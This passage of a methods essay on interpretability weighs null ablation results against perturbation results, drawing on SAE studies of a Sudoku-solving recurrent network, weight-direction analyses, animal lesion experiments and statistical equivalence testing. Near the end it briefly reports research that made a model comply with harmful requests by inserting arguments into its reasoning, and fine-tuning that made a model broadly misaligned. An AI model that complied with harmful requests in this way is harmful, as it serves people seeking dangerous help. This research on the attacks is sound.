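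A similar mismatch appeared in MTU3D, a much larger network that locates objects in 3D scans of rooms. Inside its encoder, both the attention and the Jacobian favoured nearby objects, but restoring one object's activation after corrupting it helped nearby objects no more than chance would predict. However, corrupting an object's features where they enter the encoder had a local effect (47.9%, against 35.9% by chance).

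### Clearing or replacing a whole state

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, made much larger edits to HRM. On 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, the intact network filled in 81.8% of cells correctly. Setting either z_H or z_L to zero at every step lowered this by 19.3 percentage points. But when they cleared a state at only one step, clearing z_H lowered accuracy by 6.8 points at the first step and 26.0 at the last, while clearing z_L never lowered it by more than one point at the steps they report.

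Clearing z_H only at the last step thus did more damage than clearing it at every step. The same happened on the mazes, where the share of valid routes fell by 38.5 points when z_H was cleared only at the last step and by 32.5 points when it was cleared at every step. Perhaps z_L develops differently when z_H is missing throughout, whereas a late removal leaves z_L in a state suited to a z_H that is no longer there. Rodrigues and Kang did not test this explanation. But in a recurrent network the effect of a removal evidently depends on what happened at earlier steps, even though the weights stay fixed.

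The researchers also replaced z_H at the last step of a Sudoku with the corresponding state from another puzzle. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 11.6%, about the rate expected from guessing among nine digits. The output moved towards the other puzzle's constraints and overwrote some of the given digits.

In the mazes, clearing z_L at any single step reduced the share of valid routes by at most 4.5 percentage points, but replacing it with another maze's z_L reduced the share by 43 to 56 points. The next updates can probably rebuild a cleared z_L from z_H and the maze, but after a replacement they have to overcome the other maze's route. An experimenter who only cleared z_L would have missed that later updates use it, and one who only replaced it would have overestimated how much the network depends on keeping it.

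### Probe directions and the top fifty features

Rodrigues and Kang then looked within the states for smaller parts that matter. A linear probe on z_H predicted whether a cell's digit clashed with another in its row, column or box. Its accuracy rose from 74% at the first step to about 88% at the last. Removing the probe's direction from the activation changed performance no more than removing a random direction did.

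This null result is weaker than it looks. Two probes trained for the same target from different random starts had an average cosine of only 0.71, so removing one direction leaves about half of the other's squared length (1 − 0.71²). The network also receives the puzzle again at every low-level update, so it could recompute what was removed. Finally, the network may never use clashes between digits as a separate quantity, even though an observer can read them off the provisional answer.

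For the SAE test, the researchers trained dictionaries of 2,048 features, ranked the features by activation strength, and compared removing the top ones with removing random ones. The changes in Sudoku accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Features removed | Top features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 |
| 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 |
| 50 | −3.63 | −3.42 |
| 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 |

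Only the difference at 16 features was statistically significant. With 50 features, the top and random sets also changed accuracy by similar amounts on the mazes (−2.99 and −3.35 points) and on ARC-AGI (+1.27 and +1.28). Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM distributes its computation across the state and does not depend on a compact set of important features.

The design does not support that conclusion, because the network ran on the decoded vector without the reconstruction error added back, and the study compared the results with the unedited network instead of an unablated reconstruction. The measured losses for both kinds of ablation therefore include the same loss from reconstruction, which could account for nearly all of each.

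Of the 2,048 features, 704 never fired and another 1,095 fired less than 0.1% of the time, so a random set of 50 contains about 44 features that do almost nothing. Even if the network spread its computation evenly over the active features, removing 50 of them should do far more harm than removing about six. Equal losses from the ranked and random sets are therefore a poor fit for both a distributed code and a localised one, unless the ranking picked features that fire strongly but rarely.

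HRM's training method takes gradients only through the last updates of each step, which might discourage localised features. To check this, Rodrigues and Kang trained two new versions from scratch, one with the usual method and one with gradients through the whole step. In the second version, removing the top 50 features lowered the score by 29.64 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 29.63. They take this as evidence that the distributed pattern does not come from the training method. But if the drops came from what the features do, two different sets would be unlikely to match to a hundredth of a point. A simpler explanation is that reconstruction itself caused a large drop in both conditions.

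The study's test for specialised features is also hard to pass. It correlates each feature with ten properties of a cell and requires the best correlation to be more than twice the next. Row, column and box clashes count as separate properties, yet their probe directions are almost parallel (average cosine 0.95). A feature that detected clashes in general would correlate about equally with all three and fail. One feature failed because its correlation was 0.41 with box clashes and 0.40 with its next-best property.

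The large interventions show where HRM stores its developing answer, but the SAE results leave open how it encodes that answer. Rodrigues and Kang suggest that features ranked by strength may be the wrong unit, and they propose ranking by estimated effect in future work. Miyanishi and Morimura already chose features by their effect, but they measured which cells changed rather than how much accuracy fell.

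### Directions in which the weights move

Xu's experiments on small transformers seem to offer a clearer contrast, because sparse features do not capture a structure that perturbations reveal. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) studies networks that learn arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The networks grok some of these tasks, meaning that they first memorise the training examples and only much later become accurate on new ones.

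Xu took 20 consecutive updates to the attention weights and calculated the directions in which the weights had moved most. A few leading directions separate from the rest at a boundary that Xu calls the spectral edge. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) reports two such directions in a language model with 51 million parameters and three in GPT-2 with 124 million. These are directions in the space of weights, which has 131,072 dimensions in the arithmetic networks. SAE features are directions in the space of activations, so none of the leading directions can be an SAE feature.

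The leading directions did not belong to particular attention heads. The largest share held by any head was about 14%, compared with 12.5% if all eight heads had equal shares.

The SAE test used perturbation rather than ablation. Xu moved the weights along each of the three leading directions, listed the 20 SAE features that changed most, and compared the lists by Jaccard overlap, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap ranged from 0.25 (8 of 20 features shared) to 0.60 (15 of 20). Random weight directions had average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.83, depending on the task, so the leading directions shared no more features than random ones did.

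Xu did not remove features or measure loss of accuracy. The low overlap shows that the three directions do not act on an unusually similar set of features, but it is also what one would expect if each direction acted on its own set. The result therefore gives no information about whether the features are necessary, and little about whether they could describe each direction separately.

The perturbation was a small step in weight space. Xu moved the attention weights θ along a leading direction v by 0.5% of their total length and recorded how far the final activation h moved for each pair of inputs:

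f(a, b) = ‖h(a, b; θ + εv) − h(a, b; θ)‖²

Because the step approximates a derivative, this test is more like the Jacobian than like the rotations of 40 degrees or more that push an activation off its plateau. The test also changes the computation at every position and for every input, whereas the language model perturbations described earlier moved an activation at one position.

For addition, Xu averaged f over all pairs with the same answer and tested whether these 97 averages oscillate regularly as the answer goes from 0 to 96. For the three leading directions, the strongest frequency was 25 or 26 cycles over that range. It held 16% to 40% of the power, compared with about 2% if power were spread equally across frequencies. For multiplication, a similar peak appeared at 29 cycles after Xu reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The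 reordering raised the peak's share of the power for the first direction from 5% to 32%.

"Single Fourier mode" overstates the result, because the peak holds at most 40% of the power, even after averaging over pairs with the same answer has discarded any other variation. Directions below the spectral edge are a better baseline than equal power at every frequency. For addition, one of them had a peak of 18%, higher than the 16% of the second leading direction, and another also peaked at 26 waves. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect how the trained network does addition, regardless of which direction its weights move in. For subtraction, the leading directions had no stronger peaks than the others, and for x² + y², none of the five bases Xu tried gave a dominant frequency. Xu reports these failures and does not claim an exact decomposition.

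### A direction that is flat but costly to remove

In a follow-up, *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) found the opposite pattern, with removal doing great damage and perturbation almost none. Xu trained one transformer to track the nesting depth of parentheses and another to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. Removing the two leading directions from the parentheses network's attention weights lowered its accuracy by 58 percentage points on average, while removing two random directions lowered it by less than 0.01 points. Moving the weights along the first direction hardly changed the output, with a KL divergence of at most about 0.00005.

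Xu's explanation is that the network depends on where the direction points but not on displacement along it. The formula for removal suggests a simpler one:

θ′ = θ − (θ · v_1)v_1 − (θ · v_2)v_2

Removal is itself a displacement along v_1 and v_2. If the output stayed the same at every distance in that plane, removing the two directions would do no harm. Removal does do harm, so the region where the output stays the same must end somewhere between the displacements Xu tried and the one that removal produces.

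The random control is inconclusive because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. In a space of about 100,000 weights, removing two random directions typically moves the weights by less than half a percent of their length. Removing the leading direction, v_1, may move them much further. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero during training, moves the weights along their own vector. It supplied about 95% of the update energy along v_1 at the time of grokking, so v_1 probably points partly along the weight vector. If the cosine between the two were 0.5, removing v_1 would move the weights by half their length. A fairer control would move the weights the same distance in a random direction.

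### Brief silencing and permanent damage in animal brains

In neuroscience, two ways of disabling a brain area have also given conflicting results. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats do this with precise movements that differ between animals. Earlier work had shown that rats keep the skill after permanent damage to the motor cortex. But when the researchers temporarily silenced a small part of it with the drug muscimol, performance collapsed in all five rats they tested. Stimulating the area with light also disrupted the skill.

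According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the comparison began when the laboratory's head, Bence Ölveczky, accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug. He then decided to destroy that part of the cortex completely. Ten days later, the rat could still press the lever correctly without having practised.

The researchers found the same conflict in zebra finches. They studied Nif, an area that sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is essential for song. Birds with permanent damage to Nif began to sing again after two days, and their songs were much as before. Temporarily silencing Nif with a drug reduced the song to something like the babble of young birds. Injecting the same dose closer to HVC had no effect, so the change in song was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

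Such a conflict can be read in two ways. On the recovery reading, the area normally contributes to the skill, and other parts of the brain take over after the damage. On the off-target reading, the area does not contribute to the skill, but suddenly silencing it disturbs another area that does. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations* notes that an animal may perform well after a lesion either because the missing area was never directly involved or because another area compensated for its loss.

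Otchy and colleagues chose skills they could keep the animals from practising, so relearning is unlikely to explain the recovery. In the finches, they also recorded from HVC before and after destroying Nif on one side of the brain. The main analysis used only the 4 of 11 birds that lost more than 80% of Nif. HVC's spontaneous activity dropped at once and recovered over several hours. The birds resumed singing after a little more than an hour on average, and some of their early songs were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and HVC's activity during singing had largely regained its earlier pattern. Across all 11 birds, those with more damage to Nif had larger disturbances in HVC.

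A simulation showed how this could happen. The model represented HVC as a chain of neurons, each setting off the next, with extra excitation from Nif. Without that excitation, activity travelled more slowly and often died out before the end of the chain. When the simulated neurons adjusted their firing thresholds to restore their usual activity, the chain worked again. The real birds also sang more slowly and broke off early after the damage, then recovered. Other mechanisms could produce the same result, but these recordings strongly support the off-target reading in finches. The support is weaker for the rats, because the researchers had not identified or recorded the relevant circuits.

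Otchy and colleagues call a brain area permissive if a skill needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the skill cannot get elsewhere. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* adds that an experimenter can rarely silence a whole area without affecting its neighbours. Leaving part of the area active can hide its role, and silencing its neighbours as well can exaggerate it.

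The recovery reading is right in other cases. *Methods matter* describes two areas that control rapid eye movements in primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Permanently destroying either one causes only a temporary impairment, but destroying both causes a lasting one. The joint ablation reveals a redundancy that can't be seen from the separate lesions.

### Where the comparison with networks fails

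A lesion that leaves a skill intact and an injection that disrupts it both remove activity, so the injection's effect is not equivalent to a positive perturbation result. The closest equivalent of a finite perturbation is the light stimulation in rats.

A feature ablation is closer in timing to brief silencing than to a lesion. Experimenters usually measure output in the same run, with the weights frozen, so the network has no time to readjust as HVC did. Later layers can still compensate within that run, which is called self-repair, but slow recovery cannot explain a null result. In this respect, a null result from feature ablation is better evidence against necessity than an animal's normal performance ten days after a lesion.

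The off-target reading applies more readily to positive results in networks. Pushing an activation outside its normal range, or removing something that later layers always receive, can disrupt a computation that uses no information from the edited part. The steady excitation from Nif is like an SAE feature that is active on almost every input. Researchers can separate such a feature's constant contribution from the information it carries by setting it to zero in one run and to its average in another, but a drug that silences Nif removes both.

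The edits also differ in scale. Motor cortex and Nif are populations of neurons, so silencing them is closer to clearing HRM's whole high-level state than to removing one feature. A closer counterpart to the lesion experiments would be to remove a component permanently, keep training the network on data that exclude the task, and then test the task again. If performance fell and then recovered, the retraining would have restored the remaining computation without practice on the task, as seems to have happened in the finches.

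## Weighing a null ablation against a positive sensitivity result

Even if disturbing an activation has a significant effect and removing a feature from it does not, the two effects may be the same size. Suppose the removal lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and the disturbance lowers it by 2, each with a standard error of 0.9 points. The standard error is roughly how much an estimate would vary from one sample of prompts to another. Only the second drop is significant at the usual 5% level. But the difference between the drops is half a point, with a standard error of about 1.3, so it could easily be due to chance.

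*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind in research on how language models refuse harmful requests. With 11 pairs of prompts, one patch passed the threshold for a detectable effect and a comparison patch did not, so their effects seemed to differ in kind. A direct comparison with 23 pairs showed that they differed in degree.

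Before weighing a null result against other evidence, a researcher has to work out how large an effect the data rule out and whether the experiment could have detected an effect.

### From "no significant effect" to a claim

Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.9. The drop is not significant, but how informative that is depends on the test's power, which is the probability of a significant result when the true effect has a given size. Here, a true drop of 1 point would reach significance about 20% of the time, and a true drop of 2 points about 60% of the time. The smallest drop the test can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.5 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, reports the smallest detectable effect alongside its null results.

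To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher first has to choose the smallest effect of interest. Equivalence testing then uses that value as a margin on either side of zero and runs two one-sided tests. One has to reject a drop at least as large as the margin, and the other a gain at least as large. With each test at the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins. Here the interval is

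0.4 ± 1.645 × 0.9, or about −1.1 to 1.9.

The drop is therefore equivalent to zero at a margin of 2 points but not at a margin of 1. At 1 point the result is inconclusive, since the data don't establish whether the feature matters. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence at 1 point requires a standard error of about 0.34, which would take roughly seven times as many prompts.

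The right margin depends on the explanation being tested. Suppose the behaviour accounts for 20 points of accuracy. If one feature carries it alone, removing that feature should lower accuracy by nearly 20 points, which the data in the example easily rule out. If twenty features each add an equal share, removing one should lower accuracy by 1 point, which the same data cannot rule out. So a single null result can be strong evidence that a feature does not carry the behaviour alone, yet almost no evidence against its making a small contribution.

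Researchers also have to choose the margin before they see the data. If they read it off the interval afterwards, it is an exclusion bound, which means the data rule out effects of at least that size. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* draws this distinction and treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is larger than any effect one could reasonably ignore. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, simply gives the tightest margin the data support. In the ablation example, that would be 1.9 points.

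*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also describes the opposite problem, that with more than eleven thousand paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter would differ significantly from chance. Similarly, many of the effects of Cho and colleagues' single-token features were significant but amounted to a few thousandths of a logit. An effect can differ significantly from zero and still be equivalent to zero within a sensible margin.

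A coarse measure can make a null result look more precise than it is. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), an intervention left the generated text unchanged in 1,126 of 1,164 cases for one model and 2,975 of 2,988 for another. The models always chose the most probable token, so their text could change only when a different token became the most probable. The confidence interval for such data can have both ends at zero, which the paper attributes to the coarse measure and does not count as evidence of equivalence.

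An effect that never appears in a small sample may also have a true rate well above zero. If an event never happens in n independent trials, an approximate 95% upper limit on its true rate is 3/n. In the aircraft classifier, suppressing a feature changed none of 50 predictions, so the true rate for similar images could still be as high as about 6%. Reblitz-Richardson tried to make a model comply with harmful requests by inserting arguments for their harmlessness into its reasoning. This worked in none of seven cases, so the upper limit is about 43%. In a later experiment that varied the strength of the arguments, the strongest worked in six of ten.

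### Checking that the test could find an effect

A precise estimate is no help if the edit was faulty or the measure could not detect an effect. Researchers can check for both problems by running a positive control, an intervention that should have an effect, through the same procedure. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for directions in which a model's loss is unusually flat. A fitted exponent of 2 indicates an ordinary minimum, and a larger exponent indicates a flat direction. Every direction gave an exponent close to 2. This null is informative because the same procedure returned 4.00 for a flat direction Nadaf had planted as a check.

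*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applies a positive control to SAE features from four layers across two small Pythia language models. The experiment paired each feature with the next token most over-represented when the feature fired. A feature passed if ablating it harmed predictions of that token significantly more than other predictions. Of 405 features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls, which were other features from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but were associated with different tokens.

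For the positive control, the researchers ablated the gradient of the token's logit, a direction that should affect that token strongly. The last column gives the share of these controls whose ablation harmed the prediction of that token less than it harmed other predictions.

| Model and layer | SAE features that passed | Positive controls that passed | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
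| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |

In the smaller model, 90% of the positive controls passed, but only 40% of the features did. Low sensitivity therefore probably doesn't explain most of the failures, unless the features' effects are much weaker than the controls'. The features' effects may well be weaker, since the controls use the gradient, the direction along which the token's logit changes fastest. Controls of decreasing strength would show how weak an effect can be before the test misses it.

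When a positive control fails, the problem could be the test or the control. In layer 8 of the larger model, real features passed six times as often as the positive controls. The test could evidently detect effects there, so the problem was probably the control.

The measured outcome also needs room to change. Reblitz-Richardson found that a patch swapping harmful content between prompts shifted refusals erratically in Llama-3.1-8B. This happened because the model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful prompts before the patch. The same patch shifted the model's moral judgments consistently, so the erratic refusals did not mean the patch was broken. A power calculation from saved data showed that no feasible number of extra prompts would have helped.

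Another check is whether the edit removed the information at all. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed the direction that a linear probe used and then trained a new probe on the edited activations. In every case tested, the new probe was about as accurate as the original. Jiang explains this with the example of an activation that stores the same value twice, h = (y, y). If the first probe reads the first copy, ablation leaves (0, y). A new probe can then read the second copy, and the network may do the same.

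Jiang then kept removing probe directions until no linear probe could do better than chance. In one pretrained network that tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing the whole set eliminated nearly all of it. Across two pretrained models, full removal reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Part of this gap may come from the size of the edit, because probe directions often held far more of the activation than random directions did.

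A researcher can retrain a probe in the same way after ablating an SAE feature. If the new probe still detects the concept, the null result does not show how the network would behave without that information. If the new probe fails and the behaviour persists, the null result is much better evidence that the network doesn't need the concept at that layer, at least in linear form.

Perturbation experiments also need checks. Miyanishi and Morimura measured how much noise at one cell of a puzzle harmed the network's prediction for that cell. They treated the result as unreliable when performance there fell by less than 10%, because a weak signal that is hard to distinguish from the background can look like one that has spread widely.

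### What testing many features does to nulls

If a researcher tests 50,000 features at the 5% level and none has any effect, about 2,500 will appear significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. To count as significant, an estimate must then be about 4.9 standard errors from zero instead of 2. The smallest effect detectable with 80% power rises from 2.8 to 5.7 standard errors, or from 2.5 to 5.2 points in the ablation example. An effect that a single planned test would detect 80% of the time passes the corrected threshold only about 2% of the time. A nonsignificant result after correction is therefore weak evidence that a feature does nothing.

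Correction can even make a positive result impossible. Suppose researchers rank each feature's effect against those of 500 random directions. The smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. The Holm correction is less strict than Bonferroni overall, but at the 0.05 level both require the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.05 divided by the number of features. With more than 25 features, that threshold is below 1/501, so no feature can pass, however large its effect. Researchers can avoid both problems by using some of the prompts to choose a shortlist of features and testing only those features on the remaining prompts.

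The claim that every feature in a list has a negligible effect does not need this correction, because each feature must already pass its own equivalence test. But passing these tests does not show that the features' combined effect is negligible. If ablating any one of fifty features lowers performance by 0.4 points, ablating all fifty could lower it by 20.

### Combining several results

A researcher can then weigh the evidence by how probable each result would be under each explanation. To update on a result, the researcher multiplies each explanation's probability by the probability of the result under that explanation, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, not estimates from experiments.

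| Result | Probability of the result under each explanation | One feature | Redundant set | Distributed geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Null from a single-feature ablation | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Positive finite perturbation | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Joint ablation does more harm than random sets | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
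| Moving along the shape changes answers in order | 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The single null ablation result is strong evidence against the single-feature explanation but does not distinguish between the other two. The positive perturbation result does not change the relative probabilities of the three explanations, because a large enough disturbance would affect all three kinds of code. It would matter if there were a fourth explanation, that the network does not use this part of the activation. If all four explanations started out equally likely and a positive perturbation result had a probability of only 0.1 under the fourth, the fourth's probability would fall from 0.25 to about 0.04.

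The joint ablation favours a redundant set over geometry only because its result has a probability of 0.2 under geometry. This assumes that the researcher grouped features with similar directions and so missed most of the tiles around a circle. If the researcher had found every tile, removing them would destroy the circle, and the result would have a probability of about 0.8 under geometry too. A redundant set and geometry would then each end up with a probability of 0.47, leaving 0.06 for the third hypothesis.

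The first update also assumes that the dictionary contains the right feature. If there is an even chance that it doesn't, and a null is then practically certain, the probability of a null under the one-feature explanation rises from 0.1 to 0.55. A null would then lower the probability of that explanation only from 0.33 to 0.26. In general, a weaker test brings the three probabilities of a null closer together, so a null result changes the probabilities of the explanations less.

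Multiplying probabilities in this way also assumes that the results are independent under each explanation. Ten null ablations with the same SAE could all result from a single direction that the SAE is missing, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

### What different patterns of results support

In the table, "null" means that the effect passed an equivalence test and a positive control worked. "Effect" means that the effect was larger than a matched control's. Movement along the shape counts as an effect only if the answers change in the order the shape predicts.

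| Single ablation | Joint ablation | Movement along the shape | Finite perturbation | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Similar effect | Not tested | Effect | The feature is necessary on these inputs | Whether it is sufficient alone or one of several indispensable parts |
| Small effect | Roughly the sum of the single effects | Not tested | Effect | Each feature contributes a share | What carries the rest of the behaviour |
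| Null | Effect | Not tested | Effect | The group matters jointly | Whether its members are duplicates, tiles or pieces of one split feature |
| Null | Effect | Effect | Effect | The features jointly describe a shape that affects the output | Whether the shape is continuous or a ring of separate states |
| Null | Null | Effect | Effect | The output depends on position along a shape that the chosen features do not cover | Whether the network normally uses that route |
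| Null | Null | Null | Effect | Some route leads from this place to the output | The code, which may lie in missed features, another shape or the reconstruction error |
| Effect | Effect | Not tested | Null | The features matter, and the perturbation was too small or in the wrong direction | Where the activation plateau ends |
| Null | Null | Null | Null | The output probably does not depend on this place | Effects smaller than the margin or on other inputs |

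An effective perturbation together with a null ablation fits four of these eight patterns. Those four differ in the results of the joint ablation and of movement along the shape, so these two tests are the most useful for distinguishing the explanations.

Munigety had planned for a partial result by distinguishing features that are necessary, features that contribute and features that only correlate with the answer. The name features contributed but were not necessary. The fifteen most selective ones accounted for only 31% of the activation's variance, compared with 99.7% for the whole dictionary, so other features could have carried the rest.

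### Do the nulls reflect a mismatch with geometry?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative findings about SAEs come from a mismatch between single directions and curved geometry. If a feature covers one patch of a manifold, editing it alone pushes the activation off the manifold, so we should expect a weak or erratic effect. The same idea explains why individual features can be hard to describe, and why SAEs trained from different random starts learn different features, since a circle can be tiled equally well in many ways.

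But each of these problems has other explanations. Dictionaries can differ between runs because training recovers few of the network's own features, as happened in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. The mismatch also explains a null result from ablating one tile better than one from ablating the whole group. Bhalla and colleagues themselves note that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry. Removing every feature that covers a shape should therefore remove the shape, and behaviour that survived would count against the geometric explanation. The argument is most convincing for concepts such as weekdays and character counts, where researchers have specified a shape and shown that moving along it changes the output in the right order.

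### Should researchers steer instead of ablating?

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) study how Gemma-3-4B represents its default Assistant character and the characters it plays. They argue that ablation understates what a feature does, because other features carry the same information and the model can also recover it from other tokens. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew was connected to it.

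They therefore steered each feature in both directions, adding or subtracting twice its peak strength at every token. Other carriers can replace a removed signal, but they cannot mask an added one. Steering in both directions can also reveal connections that ablation would miss. Amplifying some features made stories more poetic, while steering them the other way made the model step out of the story and comment as the Assistant.

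*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* offers some support for this view. Activating features where they were normally inactive had the expected effect for 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. But the activation test had no matched controls, so the higher rate could reflect more false positives as well as greater sensitivity.

Danilov and colleagues' control shows how serious that problem can be. They steered 50 random directions at each of three layers and applied the same test for a consistent effect that they had used on the real features. The random directions passed 72%, 60% and 40% of the time. Visible, repeatable changes in the text are therefore poor evidence that a feature does something specific.

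The content of the changes was more informative. None of the 86 random directions that passed produced the Assistant-like effects seen with some real features. If these directions had produced such effects as often as the real features did at each layer, we would expect three or four cases, and the chance of finding none would be about 3%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had selected the real features for being active in the relevant contexts.

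Reblitz-Richardson reports a more damaging control. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for harmfulness had seemed to switch 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal. A repeat of the experiment added random directions of the same length for comparison. The harmfulness direction switched no replies, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 61% or 83% of replies, depending on the steering strength. The harmfulness direction did shift the model's preference consistently towards refusal, but counting switched replies had hidden this effect and exaggerated the general effect of steering in any direction.

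Steering also tests something different from ablation. Subtracting twice a feature's peak strength moves the activation at least twice as far as removing the feature would, and the edit applies even where the feature was inactive. A positive result shows how the direction can affect the output, which is closer to showing sufficiency than necessity. Danilov and colleagues accept that steering takes the model outside its normal range. They also warn against treating the features they link to immersed storytelling and role-play as necessary or sufficient for those behaviors.

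Using both methods with controls gives stronger evidence than using either alone. Nadaf extracted a subspace for reckless versus cautious characters from a 14-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the model on data that usually makes it broadly misaligned. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension changed nothing. Adding the subspace's signal to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length did not. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so its effect was not specific to broad misalignment.

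### Do the nulls count against sparse features?

Rodrigues and Kang take the null results closer to face value. If a small set of features carried HRM's solution, removing the 50 strongest should harm the network more than removing 50 at random. It did not in Sudoku, mazes or ARC-AGI, even with dictionaries of different sizes. The hypothesis failed a clear test, and its defenders should not be free to blame redundancy or the dictionary every time this happens.

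Rodrigues and Kang infer that the two kinds of ablation are equivalent from nonsignificant p-values of 0.43, 0.18 and 0.94, which do not establish equivalence. However, the first two p-values and the reported accuracies give rough 90% intervals, assuming approximately normal estimates. For Sudoku, ablating the top 50 features lowered accuracy by 0.2 points more than ablating the random 50, with an interval from about 0.3 points less to 0.7 points more. For mazes, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points less, with an interval from 0.8 points less to 0.1 points more. Both intervals lie within 1 point of zero, so the data support equivalence at that margin, a stronger result than the p-values alone suggest.

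The equivalence, though, is between the total harm from two procedures that share the same reconstruction loss, and the features were ranked only by activation strength. The result counts against the idea that HRM's most strongly active features are especially important, but it does not rule out a small set of important features that a different ranking would find. The choice of ranking made a large difference in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. The case against sparse localisation in HRM would be much stronger if ablating the features with the largest estimated effects still did no more harm than ablating matched active features, with the reconstruction error restored and a planted feature detected as a positive control.
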